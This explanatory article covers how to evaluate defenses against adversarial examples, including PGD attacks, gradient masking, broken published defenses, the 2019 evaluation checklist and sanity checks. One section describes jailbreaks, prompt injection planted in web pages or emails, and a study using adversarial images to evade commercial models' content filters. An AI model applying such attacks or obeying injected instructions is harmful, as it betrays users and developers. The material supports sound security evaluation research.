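# Checklists for evaluating adversarial defenses, from image classifiers to language models

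## What is an adversarial defense, and why is it hard to test?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an attacker adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. An image classifier then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, while a person still sees a panda. An adversarial defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail.

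In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) counted more than 200 papers on defenses posted by 2018. Most of the defenses that other people then re-tested proved far weaker than first reported, in large part because the original tests were flawed. Two later papers aimed to improve the testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist for evaluators in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses and documented how in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

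### What a robustness claim consists of

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", pointed out that the field has no agreed definition of it. Research on images mostly uses a narrow definition because no defense can hold against every change. An attacker who may alter the whole image can replace it with a picture of something else. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which is the set of attacker goals, knowledge and capabilities under which they claim the defense holds. For images, the main limit on capability is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. An altered image x′ is then an adversarial example for the original x if it is within distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it.

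A common limit on an attacker's changes is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255, making 3,072 numbers. The usual measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number, so the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the picture looks much the same to a person. That leaves 17 choices for most of the numbers, or roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures, which is too many to check.

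The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see the outputs, sometimes only the top label.

Two scores express the result. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked cases, that reach the attacker's goal. The two often seem to add up to 100%, but the meaning of a success rate depends on which cases are in its denominator. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) counts every test image, including those the model already gets wrong. It reports a 52% success rate for an attack that leaves a classifier with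 48% robust accuracy, although the model misclassifies about 36% of the images without any attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Attackers usually use the same mathematics that trains the model instead of guessing at random. A network's loss, L, is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

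The most widely used method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. (The name is a little misleading, since the attack climbs.) It repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The attack starts at a random point x₀ within the budget. It computes the gradient ∇L, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the picture, and keeps only the sign of each slope. Then it moves every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, the projection Π moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge.

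Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. If the random start moves the red value in our example from 120 to 117 and the slope stays positive, the value climbs through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, which is over budget, so the projection sets it to 128. All 3,072 numbers move this way at once, and after enough rounds the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

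The number of steps an attack takes affects how robust a defense appears. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had protected by adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. The network's accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single large step. It fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who used only the single-step attack would, in good faith, have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

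### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient at the current image leads toward an adversarial example. The attack is like walking uphill in fog, where each possible image is a place on the ground, the loss is the height, and the attacker can only go by the slope underfoot. If a defense flattens the ground near the starting point or covers it with spikes, the slope no longer leads the attacker to the hills nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

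*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains gradient masking with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts those percentages, so an attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. If the classifier reports only "airplane", tiny changes no longer alter the output, and the attacker loses that information. But the model still mistakes the same images for cats. The attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the hidden one, find adversarial examples on the substitute, and send them to the hidden model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term gradient masking, tried this on a network trained to withstand small changes, and the network misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples. Training against larger changes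 stopped the attack.

A model's gradients can vanish simply because its raw scores are large. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the probability of the winning class to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss function then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero almost everywhere. The model had 81.30% accuracy without attack and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss. Under AutoAttack, their fixed set of four different attacks, its accuracy fell to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made the gradients usable again.

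The other common case is a jagged loss surface. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks trained only on single-step adversarial examples. These networks had learned to make the loss curve sharply near each image, so the gradient there was a poor predictor of the loss farther away. Taking a small random step before the gradient step made the attack much stronger. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares how the loss changes along the gradient direction. In an undefended model it rises quickly and stays high, while in a model with masked gradients it spikes close to the image and then collapses.

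The problem has not gone away. The defense that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024 adds random noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack left it with 61.8% robust accuracy. Plots of the loss were extremely spiky, so Zhang and colleagues worked around the spikes:

| Attack on the same defense | Robust accuracy left |
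|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy that takes a plain average of the layers, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with the gradient averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of the techniques was new.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Carlini and colleagues show why trying many inputs and counting the failures, as in ordinary software testing, does not work for adversarial defenses. If a system fails one time in a billion, the chance of seeing even one failure in a million random inputs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%. In such a test, the system is practically indistinguishable from one that never fails. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures, so evaluators have to do the same.

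Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that "a defender must show no attack can succeed", while an attacker needs only one that does. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, because anyone can check that the altered image is within the perturbation budget and that the model gets it wrong. A failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attacker searched badly. Carlini and colleagues warn that the cause of failure is very often a correctable error in applying the attack.

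Measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, adversarial examples exist for 80, and an attack finds them for 50. The evaluator reports 50% robust accuracy, but the true figure is 20%. A better attack can lower the reported figure toward 20%, but no valid attack can lower it further. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack and a variant that takes slightly more compute on 49 published models, they got a lower figure than originally reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

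Proving a lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Such proofs exist, but as of 2019 they covered only small budgets on specific sets of images, and the best unproven defenses appeared to be far more robust. The evidence for most defenses is therefore that attacks against them have failed.

An attacker's mistake can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The first version of the 2024 re-test ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the output of the one before, so the final images could be up to ten times further from the originals than the threat model allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the error. The corrected attack still broke the defense, but the original results did not refute the designers' claims.

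The result of a test depends on how hard the tester tries to break the defense, and running old attacks is a poor measure of that effort. Carlini gives the analogy of a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. After someone breaks it, the inventor switches to 14 places and truthfully announces that the known attack no longer works. An oblivious attack ignores the defense it is used against, like trying to reverse a shift of 13 on the new cipher. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. A failed attack is little evidence that a defense works unless the attack was adaptive.

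### The breaks of 2017 and 2018

Two papers showed that these kinds of test can give very different results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers. These methods try to identify adversarial examples so that a system can reject them instead of classifying them. One method retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples that an oblivious attacker had made for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger than before.

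The other methods did little better. Six of the ten were significantly weaker than believed, even against an attacker who did not know a defense was in place. Against attacks tailored to them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The success of these attacks depended heavily on the loss function, which had to reward fooling the classifier and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss function often made a defense look much stronger than it was.

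A year later, Athalye and two colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They tested the nine whose authors argued for white-box robustness without a proof, and left out two with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defense. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model of its original paper. One of the seven was a detection method that its authors had not proposed as a defense, so counting it as a broken defense is slightly unfair. The other two of the nine were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

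One of the broken defenses resized each image at random and padded its edges before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense using gradients averaged over randomly drawn transformations, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

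The original image attack still works. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public image models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested whether the images could make models misidentify people or could evade content filters, and measured success rates between 22% and 100% across six models.

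Most attacks on language models use text, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user uses a prompt to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the user. The attacker plants instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task.

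Testing a defense against jailbreaks or prompt injection is similar to testing an image classifier. The designers claim that no input within the attacker's power will reach the attacker's goal, and the evaluator looks for a counterexample. For a jailbreak, the input is the whole prompt and the goal is a forbidden answer. For prompt injection, the input is a passage in someone else's document, and the goal may be an action, such as forwarding private mail. If a model refuses 500 jailbreak prompts collected from earlier papers, it has withstood a static attack set, which is a fixed collection of known attacks. Someone who knows how the new filter works can write a prompt that is not in the collection, so the measured refusal rate is again an upper bound. Unlike tests on images, these tests have no natural ε, and someone has to judge whether an answer really gives the attacker what they wanted.

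## What does the 2019 guidance ask an evaluator to do?

In 2018 Carlini turned a conference talk on testing defenses into a web page of advice for evaluators. Its one prerequisite is that designers actively attack their own defense, and it makes thirteen recommendations about which attacks to run and how to check the results. A notice at the top now refers readers to the fuller paper that replaced it, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared in February 2019. Four of the paper's nine authors were at Google Brain, three at MIT and two at the University of Tübingen.

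The guidance's nine authors included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. Athalye and Carlini had broken most of the ICLR defenses. Mądry and Tsipras had designed the adversarial training that withstood the attacks. Goodfellow had co-designed one of the broken defenses, which recoded each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but Athalye's team reduced that to 30%, well below what the same kind of training achieved without the recoding.

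Carlini and colleagues wrote for designers of defenses and for the people who read and review their papers. They estimated that only one paper set out to re-test existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Carlini (2019) put the number of proposals at several hundred in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Most of the evidence therefore came from the designers' own tests.

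The first part of the paper sets out principles that the authors expected to last, and the second is a checklist of common mistakes that they expected to go out of date. Much of the first part was new. The 2018 page had no section on threat models and did not mention releasing code or reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Goals and capabilities

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can properly test the claim that a model is robust. A critic could trivially refute the claim by replacing the image with a different one, or the designers could dismiss every successful attack as a kind they never meant to defend against.

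This applies even to researchers who are not worried about a real attacker. Some study adversarial examples to protect a system from people who would profit from fooling it. Others want to know how badly a system could behave in the worst case, or use robustness to measure how far machines are from human abilities. The motive affects which assumptions are reasonable. Someone protecting a spam filter may assume that spammers have no direct access to the model, but that assumption would make little sense in a study of the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car's vision system.

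An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of mistake helps the attacker. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and usually gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program.

Most work on images limits the attacker by capping the distance D(x, x′) between the original and the altered input, but the right measure of distance depends on the data. Suppose each input is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a program uses the network. The largest change to any one feature is then either 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ limit allows the attacker to change either nothing or everything. Counting the changed features, which is the ℓ0 norm, makes more sense. For malware, even that may be unsuitable, since the attacker can change the program as much as they like as long as it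 still does its damage.

Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp-norm limits on changes to an input do not match real threats well. They defend these limits as precise enough for careful work, and argue that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This argument is convincing when an attacker can upload an image file and set every pixel, but weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign.

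A threat model should limit what the attacker may change, but not how long they may search. In 2018 Carlini wrote that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The 2019 paper gives the same advice, but with "few" instead of "no".

### Two measures of robustness

Once the goals and capabilities are fixed, robustness becomes a number that someone could in principle compute. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

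$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input with correct label y, drawn from the data 𝒳, and f(x′) is the model's output on the altered input. For each input, the max selects the permitted change that makes the model perform worst. The 𝔼 then averages the results over all inputs.

The other definition is the expected minimum distance to an adversarial example:

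$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

The set A contains every input that counts as a success for the attacker. In an untargeted attack, these are the inputs the model labels as anything other than y. In a targeted attack, they are the inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label.

If a test set has three images whose nearest adversarial examples are at distances of 2, 6 and 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, the expected minimum distance is 7. With a budget of 8 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected worst-case loss is 2/3, because the attacker can reach an adversarial example for two of the three images. Robust accuracy is the remaining 1/3.

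A few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs give a good estimate of the average in both formulas. The max or min inside the brackets is harder to compute. Evaluators can't check every possible image, even for CIFAR-10, so they run an attack and use the best image it finds.

An imperfect attack makes the model look more robust under both definitions. If the attack gets stuck on the second of the three images and finds no adversarial example closer than 10, the evaluator will report an average distance of 8.3 and a robust accuracy of 2/3.

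### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues borrow a rule from cryptography for what to assume the attacker knows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, because an army can choose a new key if one leaks but would have to invent a new cipher if a secret design leaked.

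Under Kerckhoffs' principle, evaluators of machine learning defenses should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the attacker cannot see the model's weights. The 2019 guidance goes further and covers only white-box tests. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but not vice versa.

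Designers may still keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. The attacker may know how the defense draws them, but learning one draw does not help to predict the next.

Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a defense that adds one fixed, secret vector to the network's output. An attacker who knows the rest of the model can compute what the output would have been without the vector. Subtracting that from the output they observe gives them the vector, which stays the same for every later input.

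By these standards, a model's weights are a questionable secret for a defense to rely on. Replacing them can require retraining the model, and the 2016 experiments with substitute models showed that an attacker may not need them.

A defense can have a legitimate secret and still be weak. The 2018 defense that resized and padded each image at random used fresh randomness, but an attack that averaged over many draws defeated it. Carlini and colleagues warn designers not to rely on a huge number of possible random draws, because an image that fools the model under a moderate number of them will often fool it under the rest.

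### What counts as a break

The threat model applies to attackers as well as designers. If designers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance) of at most 1.5, anyone who wants to break the defense has to stay within that limit. An adversarial example that exceeds it but has a small ℓ∞ norm may be worth publishing, but it is outside what the designers claimed.

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) deliberately tested a defense outside its threat model. Mądry's group had released a network that classifies handwritten digits and had invited attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps the total change small but lets individual pixels change a lot. They built their examples on three undefended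 networks and then tried them on the defended one.

At one setting, their untargeted attack fooled the network on 99.6% of 1,000 digits. PGD did about as well, at 99.9%, but needed more than four times as much total change. The largest change to a pixel in their own examples averaged 0.999, so almost every image had at least one pixel that went nearly all the way from black to white or the reverse. They also printed sample images to show how little the changes stand out, but those came from a gentler setting at which the attack succeeded only 39.9% of the time.

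Sharma and Chen reasonably called the 0.3 limit unrealistic, since a person can still read a digit with a few flipped pixels. But when they retrained the network to withstand changes of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits, about what guessing would give. The limit seems to have been close to the most that this training method could handle. Their result is a good reason to doubt the defense's practical usefulness, but it does not contradict the original claim about changes of up to 0.3. Carlini and colleagues cite the paper as an example of useful research that is not a break.

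In his 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini held attackers to a higher standard than designers. He wrote on one slide that errors in evaluating a defense are okay, but errors in evaluating an attack are not. A likely reason is that other people will attack a weak defense and expose it, whereas a mistaken claim to have broken a good defense may lead everyone to abandon it.

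### Attackers who do not know about the defense

Some designers test a defense only with oblivious attacks, which don't take the defense into account. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this "zero-knowledge" threat model. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against earlier defenses, so those attacks may fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to security.

Carlini had given a blunter reason in 2018, which was that well over half of the published defenses already worked against attackers who used only existing algorithms, so one more such defense added nothing. He also criticized what he described as the most common comparison, in which designers compare their own defense's score under old attacks with an earlier defense's score under attacks built specifically for it. If the new defense scores 90% and the old one 10%, those figures don't show which is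 stronger.

Carlini and Wagner used an oblivious, or zero-knowledge, attacker in their 2017 study of detection methods, but only to show that some methods failed even against that. According to the 2019 paper, they regret not making this explicit and discourage researchers from citing the study to support zero-knowledge tests.

An oblivious test represents some real attackers, at least until they look into how the defense works. It is also a useful minimum requirement, because a defense that fails it needs no further testing.

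Carlini and colleagues want designers to change roles once the defense is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. This is difficult for people who have just spent months building it, and the paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". The designers should ask why existing attacks might work poorly against their defense, then modify those attacks to get around the obstacle or design new ones. They should imagine an attacker the paper calls "infinitely thorough", who will spend whatever time it takes to find the best attack.

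### The checklist

The checklist has 25 items in three tiers. Many of them are sanity checks, which test whether the attack is working properly.

| Tier | When it matters | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws (9 items) | An error here can invalidate any claim of robustness | Do not follow the list mindlessly; state a precise threat model; use adaptive attacks; release code and trained models; report accuracy without attack, plus a ROC curve if the defense rejects inputs; run basic sanity tests; plot attack success against the budget; verify that adaptive attacks do best; describe all attacks and their settings |
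| Common pitfalls (9 items) | Important where they apply, but many defenses are exempt from some of them | Use diverse attacks; try attacks that need no gradients, including one that sees only the top label; transfer examples from a similar model; average over any randomness; approximate components that have no usable gradient; check that attacks have converged; investigate attack settings; compare with earlier work; test general-purpose defenses under broader threat models |
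| Special cases (7 items) | Useful for a smaller share of defenses, or as extra evidence | Look for a provable guarantee; attack with random noise; run both targeted and untargeted attacks; remove parts of the defense and attack again; validate new attacks on models known to be weak; consider data other than images; report success per example |

Releasing code is in the top tier because even careful evaluators make subtle mistakes, and other people find them more easily when they have the original program. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses that Athalye's team examined had complete code available at the time, and the team spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the same trained model they tested, since results from a different one may not be comparable. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defense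 on a given input. Designers tend to write code that runs large evaluations quickly, but someone starting an attack needs simple, correct code.

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. A defense that lowers it may do more harm than good, particularly where attacks are rare and the mistakes they cause have minor consequences.

Evaluating a defense that rejects suspicious inputs includes measuring how many ordinary inputs it also rejects, since a detector that rejected everything would stop every adversarial example but be useless. Many detectors calculate a suspicion score and reject any input above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial examples when it also rejects 20% of ordinary photographs,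 but only 60% when it rejects 1% of ordinary photographs. Designers who reported only the 95% would omit how many ordinary photographs the detector rejects at that setting, which is what a user most needs to know.

Reporting success per example can also change a result. Imagine that one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. An evaluator who reports only the best single attack will give the model 50% robust accuracy. A real attacker could try both attacks on each image and would succeed every time, so the correct figure is 0%. In symbols, let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. The evaluator should then report

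$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x)) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x)).$$

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the two figures are often very close.

Running more attacks helps only if they are different. One older method differs from PGD mainly in lacking the random start, so an evaluator learns little more by running both. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, to a "massive table" of similar ones.

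The 2019 guidance is equally strict about the figures for earlier defenses. If a defense's designers claimed 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced it to 80%, everyone should use 80% from then on, because the original result was wrong.

### The authors' warnings

Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They included each item because they knew of several faulty evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw. Because the list is based on past mistakes, it may miss new ones that come with new defense designs. They thought it likely that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item.

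A reviewer who simply counted ticks could also have marked down the best defense available, Mądry's adversarial training. The 2019 guidance named it as one of the strongest defenses then known and noted that it did not tick every box, but did not specify which ones it missed. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) had gone further and called it the only defense with any demonstrated robustness.

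In the 2019 talk, Carlini called tests that only imitate a security evaluation "cargo cult evaluations." One slide lists six conferences from 2016 to 2018 and marks at least some of the defenses from each as broken.

The authors called the checklist a living document and promised to update it as the common mistakes changed. The changelog in its public repository has only two entries, one for the initial version and one, two days later, for a note explaining the order of the authors. (Both are dated 2018, evidently a slip for 2019.)

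However, the authors revised the text without recording the changes there. The repository version gives more advice than the February 2019 paper on running an attack from several random starting points and keeping the best result. It also tells evaluators to check that the attack's loss has leveled off, because an attack may still be making progress when its success rate appears to have stopped rising.

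The 2019 guidance says that limiting the attacker's computing power could be interesting if designers could formally state how much computation an attack requires, as cryptographers do by relying on problems they assume to be hard. Its authors knew of no defense that achieved this.

These revisions mostly refine the testing of image classifiers. The section on other kinds of data still has only one sentence on language, which says that text is discrete and that defenses are often harder to apply to it.

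## How do sanity checks reveal that the attack has failed, not the defense succeeded?

An evaluator does not know a model's true robustness, but sanity checks can test whether the measured results contradict facts that must hold for every model. For instance, an attacker who may change an image more can't do worse. If the results contradict such a fact, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist, and its failures are not good evidence for the defense. Several of the checks on the 2019 checklist come from Athalye and colleagues, who in 2018 listed five behaviors that point to masked gradients.

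### Larger budgets

Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255 of it. An adversarial example that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the true attack success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. The cause may simply be too few steps. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the budget, so an evaluator who raises the budget should also raise the number of steps.

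With no limit on how much it can change an image, an attack must succeed every time, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A success rate below 100% means the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly. Because the correct rate is always 100%, the success rate of an unlimited attack doesn't measure the strength of the defense. The useful measure is the mean or median distance the attack had to move each image.

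Robust accuracy has to fall sharply well before the attacker's budget becomes unlimited. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every pixel value is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image solid gray. The gray image contains no information about the original, and CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so whatever label the model gives is right for one image in ten. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%. In practice, it should fall to that level at a smaller ε, since noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable to people.

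Handwritten digits tolerate more noise, and people can often read them even at 0.3. But the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so any reported median distance to adversarial examples above that must be wrong.

### A healthy curve and a suspicious one

Plotting accuracy against the budget combines these checks. The figures below are invented, for two CIFAR-10 models under the same PGD attack.

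| Budget (out of 255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 77% | 67% | 46% | 14% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 86% | 80% | 75% | 68% | 61% | 64% | 57% | 55% |

Model B looks far better at the usual budget of 8, but its measured accuracy rises from 61% to 64% when the budget doubles from 16 to 32. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so at 32 the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3 of every 100 images. At 128, the attacker could turn every image gray and leave at most 10% accuracy, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at least 45 of every 100 images.

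The 68% figure at a budget of 8 could still be correct, but the same attack produced it, so there is little reason to trust it. If the evaluator had stopped the curve at a budget of 16, model B would have looked like a strong defense that weakens slowly.

Model A's curve is realistic. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives accuracies of 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% for its defense at budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64.

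PGD needs a separate run for each budget, but some attacks search for the nearest adversarial example and produce the whole accuracy curve in one run. If such an attack finds examples for five images at distances of 3, 5, 9, 14 and 40, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 8 and 20% at a budget of 16. This curve can never rise, however badly the attack works, because a larger budget can only add successes. A steady decline therefore doesn't show that the attack works well, and the evaluator has to check the budget at which accuracy reaches zero.

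### Stronger attacks should win

An iterative attack such as PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it should succeed more often than the single-step fast gradient sign method. If it does not, it has probably stopped at a local maximum of the loss, although another perturbation within the budget would raise the loss further. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. The loss should rise at most steps, and if it jumps up and down instead, a smaller step size may help.

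A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as any black-box one. PGD is only one white-box attack and may not be the best. If a black-box attack beats PGD, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

Evaluators can compare PGD with several attacks that don't need the model's gradients. Some estimate the gradient from how the model's confidence changes when an image is slightly altered. These can fail for the same reason as PGD if, for example, the defense rounds its confidence scores. Hard-label attacks use only the top label and move along the border between two classes toward the original image. They give a defense fewer ways to interfere by accident but need many more queries, and it is not unusual for black-box attacks to take over 100,000. As of 2019, gradient-free attacks did badly against randomized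 defenses, so outperforming them there was only weak evidence that PGD was working properly.

The crudest comparison is random search. A random point within the budget is rarely adversarial, even when following gradients quickly finds one that is. If random sampling succeeds on an image where PGD failed, PGD can be improved. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 points or more. The 2024 defense paper sampled only 100 for each image that PGD had failed to break, so finding no adversarial examples did very little to support its case. Its other comparisons were more informative. Accuracy was 76.31% under one step of PGD, 59.17% on examples transferred from another model, and 43.65% under twenty steps of white-box PGD.

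### Comparing image by image

Overall success rates can hide a failed check. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 45. PGD has the higher success rate, as it should. But if 20 of those 45 are images that PGD could not break, then PGD missed at least 20 adversarial examples, and the two attacks together break 80 images. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when a gradient attack is working. They advise looking at what the images have in common and why the gradient attack failed on them.

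In this example, the model's accuracy is 40% under the best single attack but 20% under the checklist's per-example score, which uses the best attack for each image. The two figures are usually close, so a wide gap is a warning sign, suggesting that each attack is failing for a different reason.

The per-example score can also clear up some confused comparisons between defenses, such as when a paper reports that one defense is stronger against attack X and another against attack Y. Each defense should instead get one score, computed over all the attacks under the same threat model.

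### Has the attack finished?

An attack that stops too early misses adversarial examples. The simplest check is to double the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the original number was too small, and the evaluator should keep increasing it until the rate levels off. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of size 1, white-box attacks generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, although Carlini and colleagues mention cases that needed a million.

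Doubling the number of steps can't detect an attack that never moves from its starting point. If the gradient is zero everywhere, 10,000 steps achieve no more than 10. Removing the limit on perturbation size would reveal the problem, because the attack would still fail when it should succeed.

Sometimes an attack appears to fail because of a fault in its software. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image it reached, discarding earlier ones even if they had fooled the model.

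### Cases where the attack ought to succeed

Another way to test an attack is to weaken the defense on purpose. For a randomized defense, the evaluator can use the same random numbers every time. If the designers credit the randomness for the defense's robustness, an attack should now succeed. If it still fails, something else is blocking it, and the evaluator should fix that first. The evaluator can then bring the randomness back gradually and check that the attack's success rate falls.

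Designers often add some parts to a defense for security and others to repair side effects, such as lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the security parts, keeping the others, and attacking what remains. If the model still seems robust, it is probably breaking the attack by accident. Likewise, if a defense has a setting that supposedly makes attacks harder, turning it down should make the model vulnerable.

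An evaluator who invents a new attack also has to show that it can break some model, because it is easy to design an attack that fails against all of them. Suitable targets are defenses that others have already broken or models built to be insecure. Even papers about attacks often test them poorly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes comparisons that use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation.

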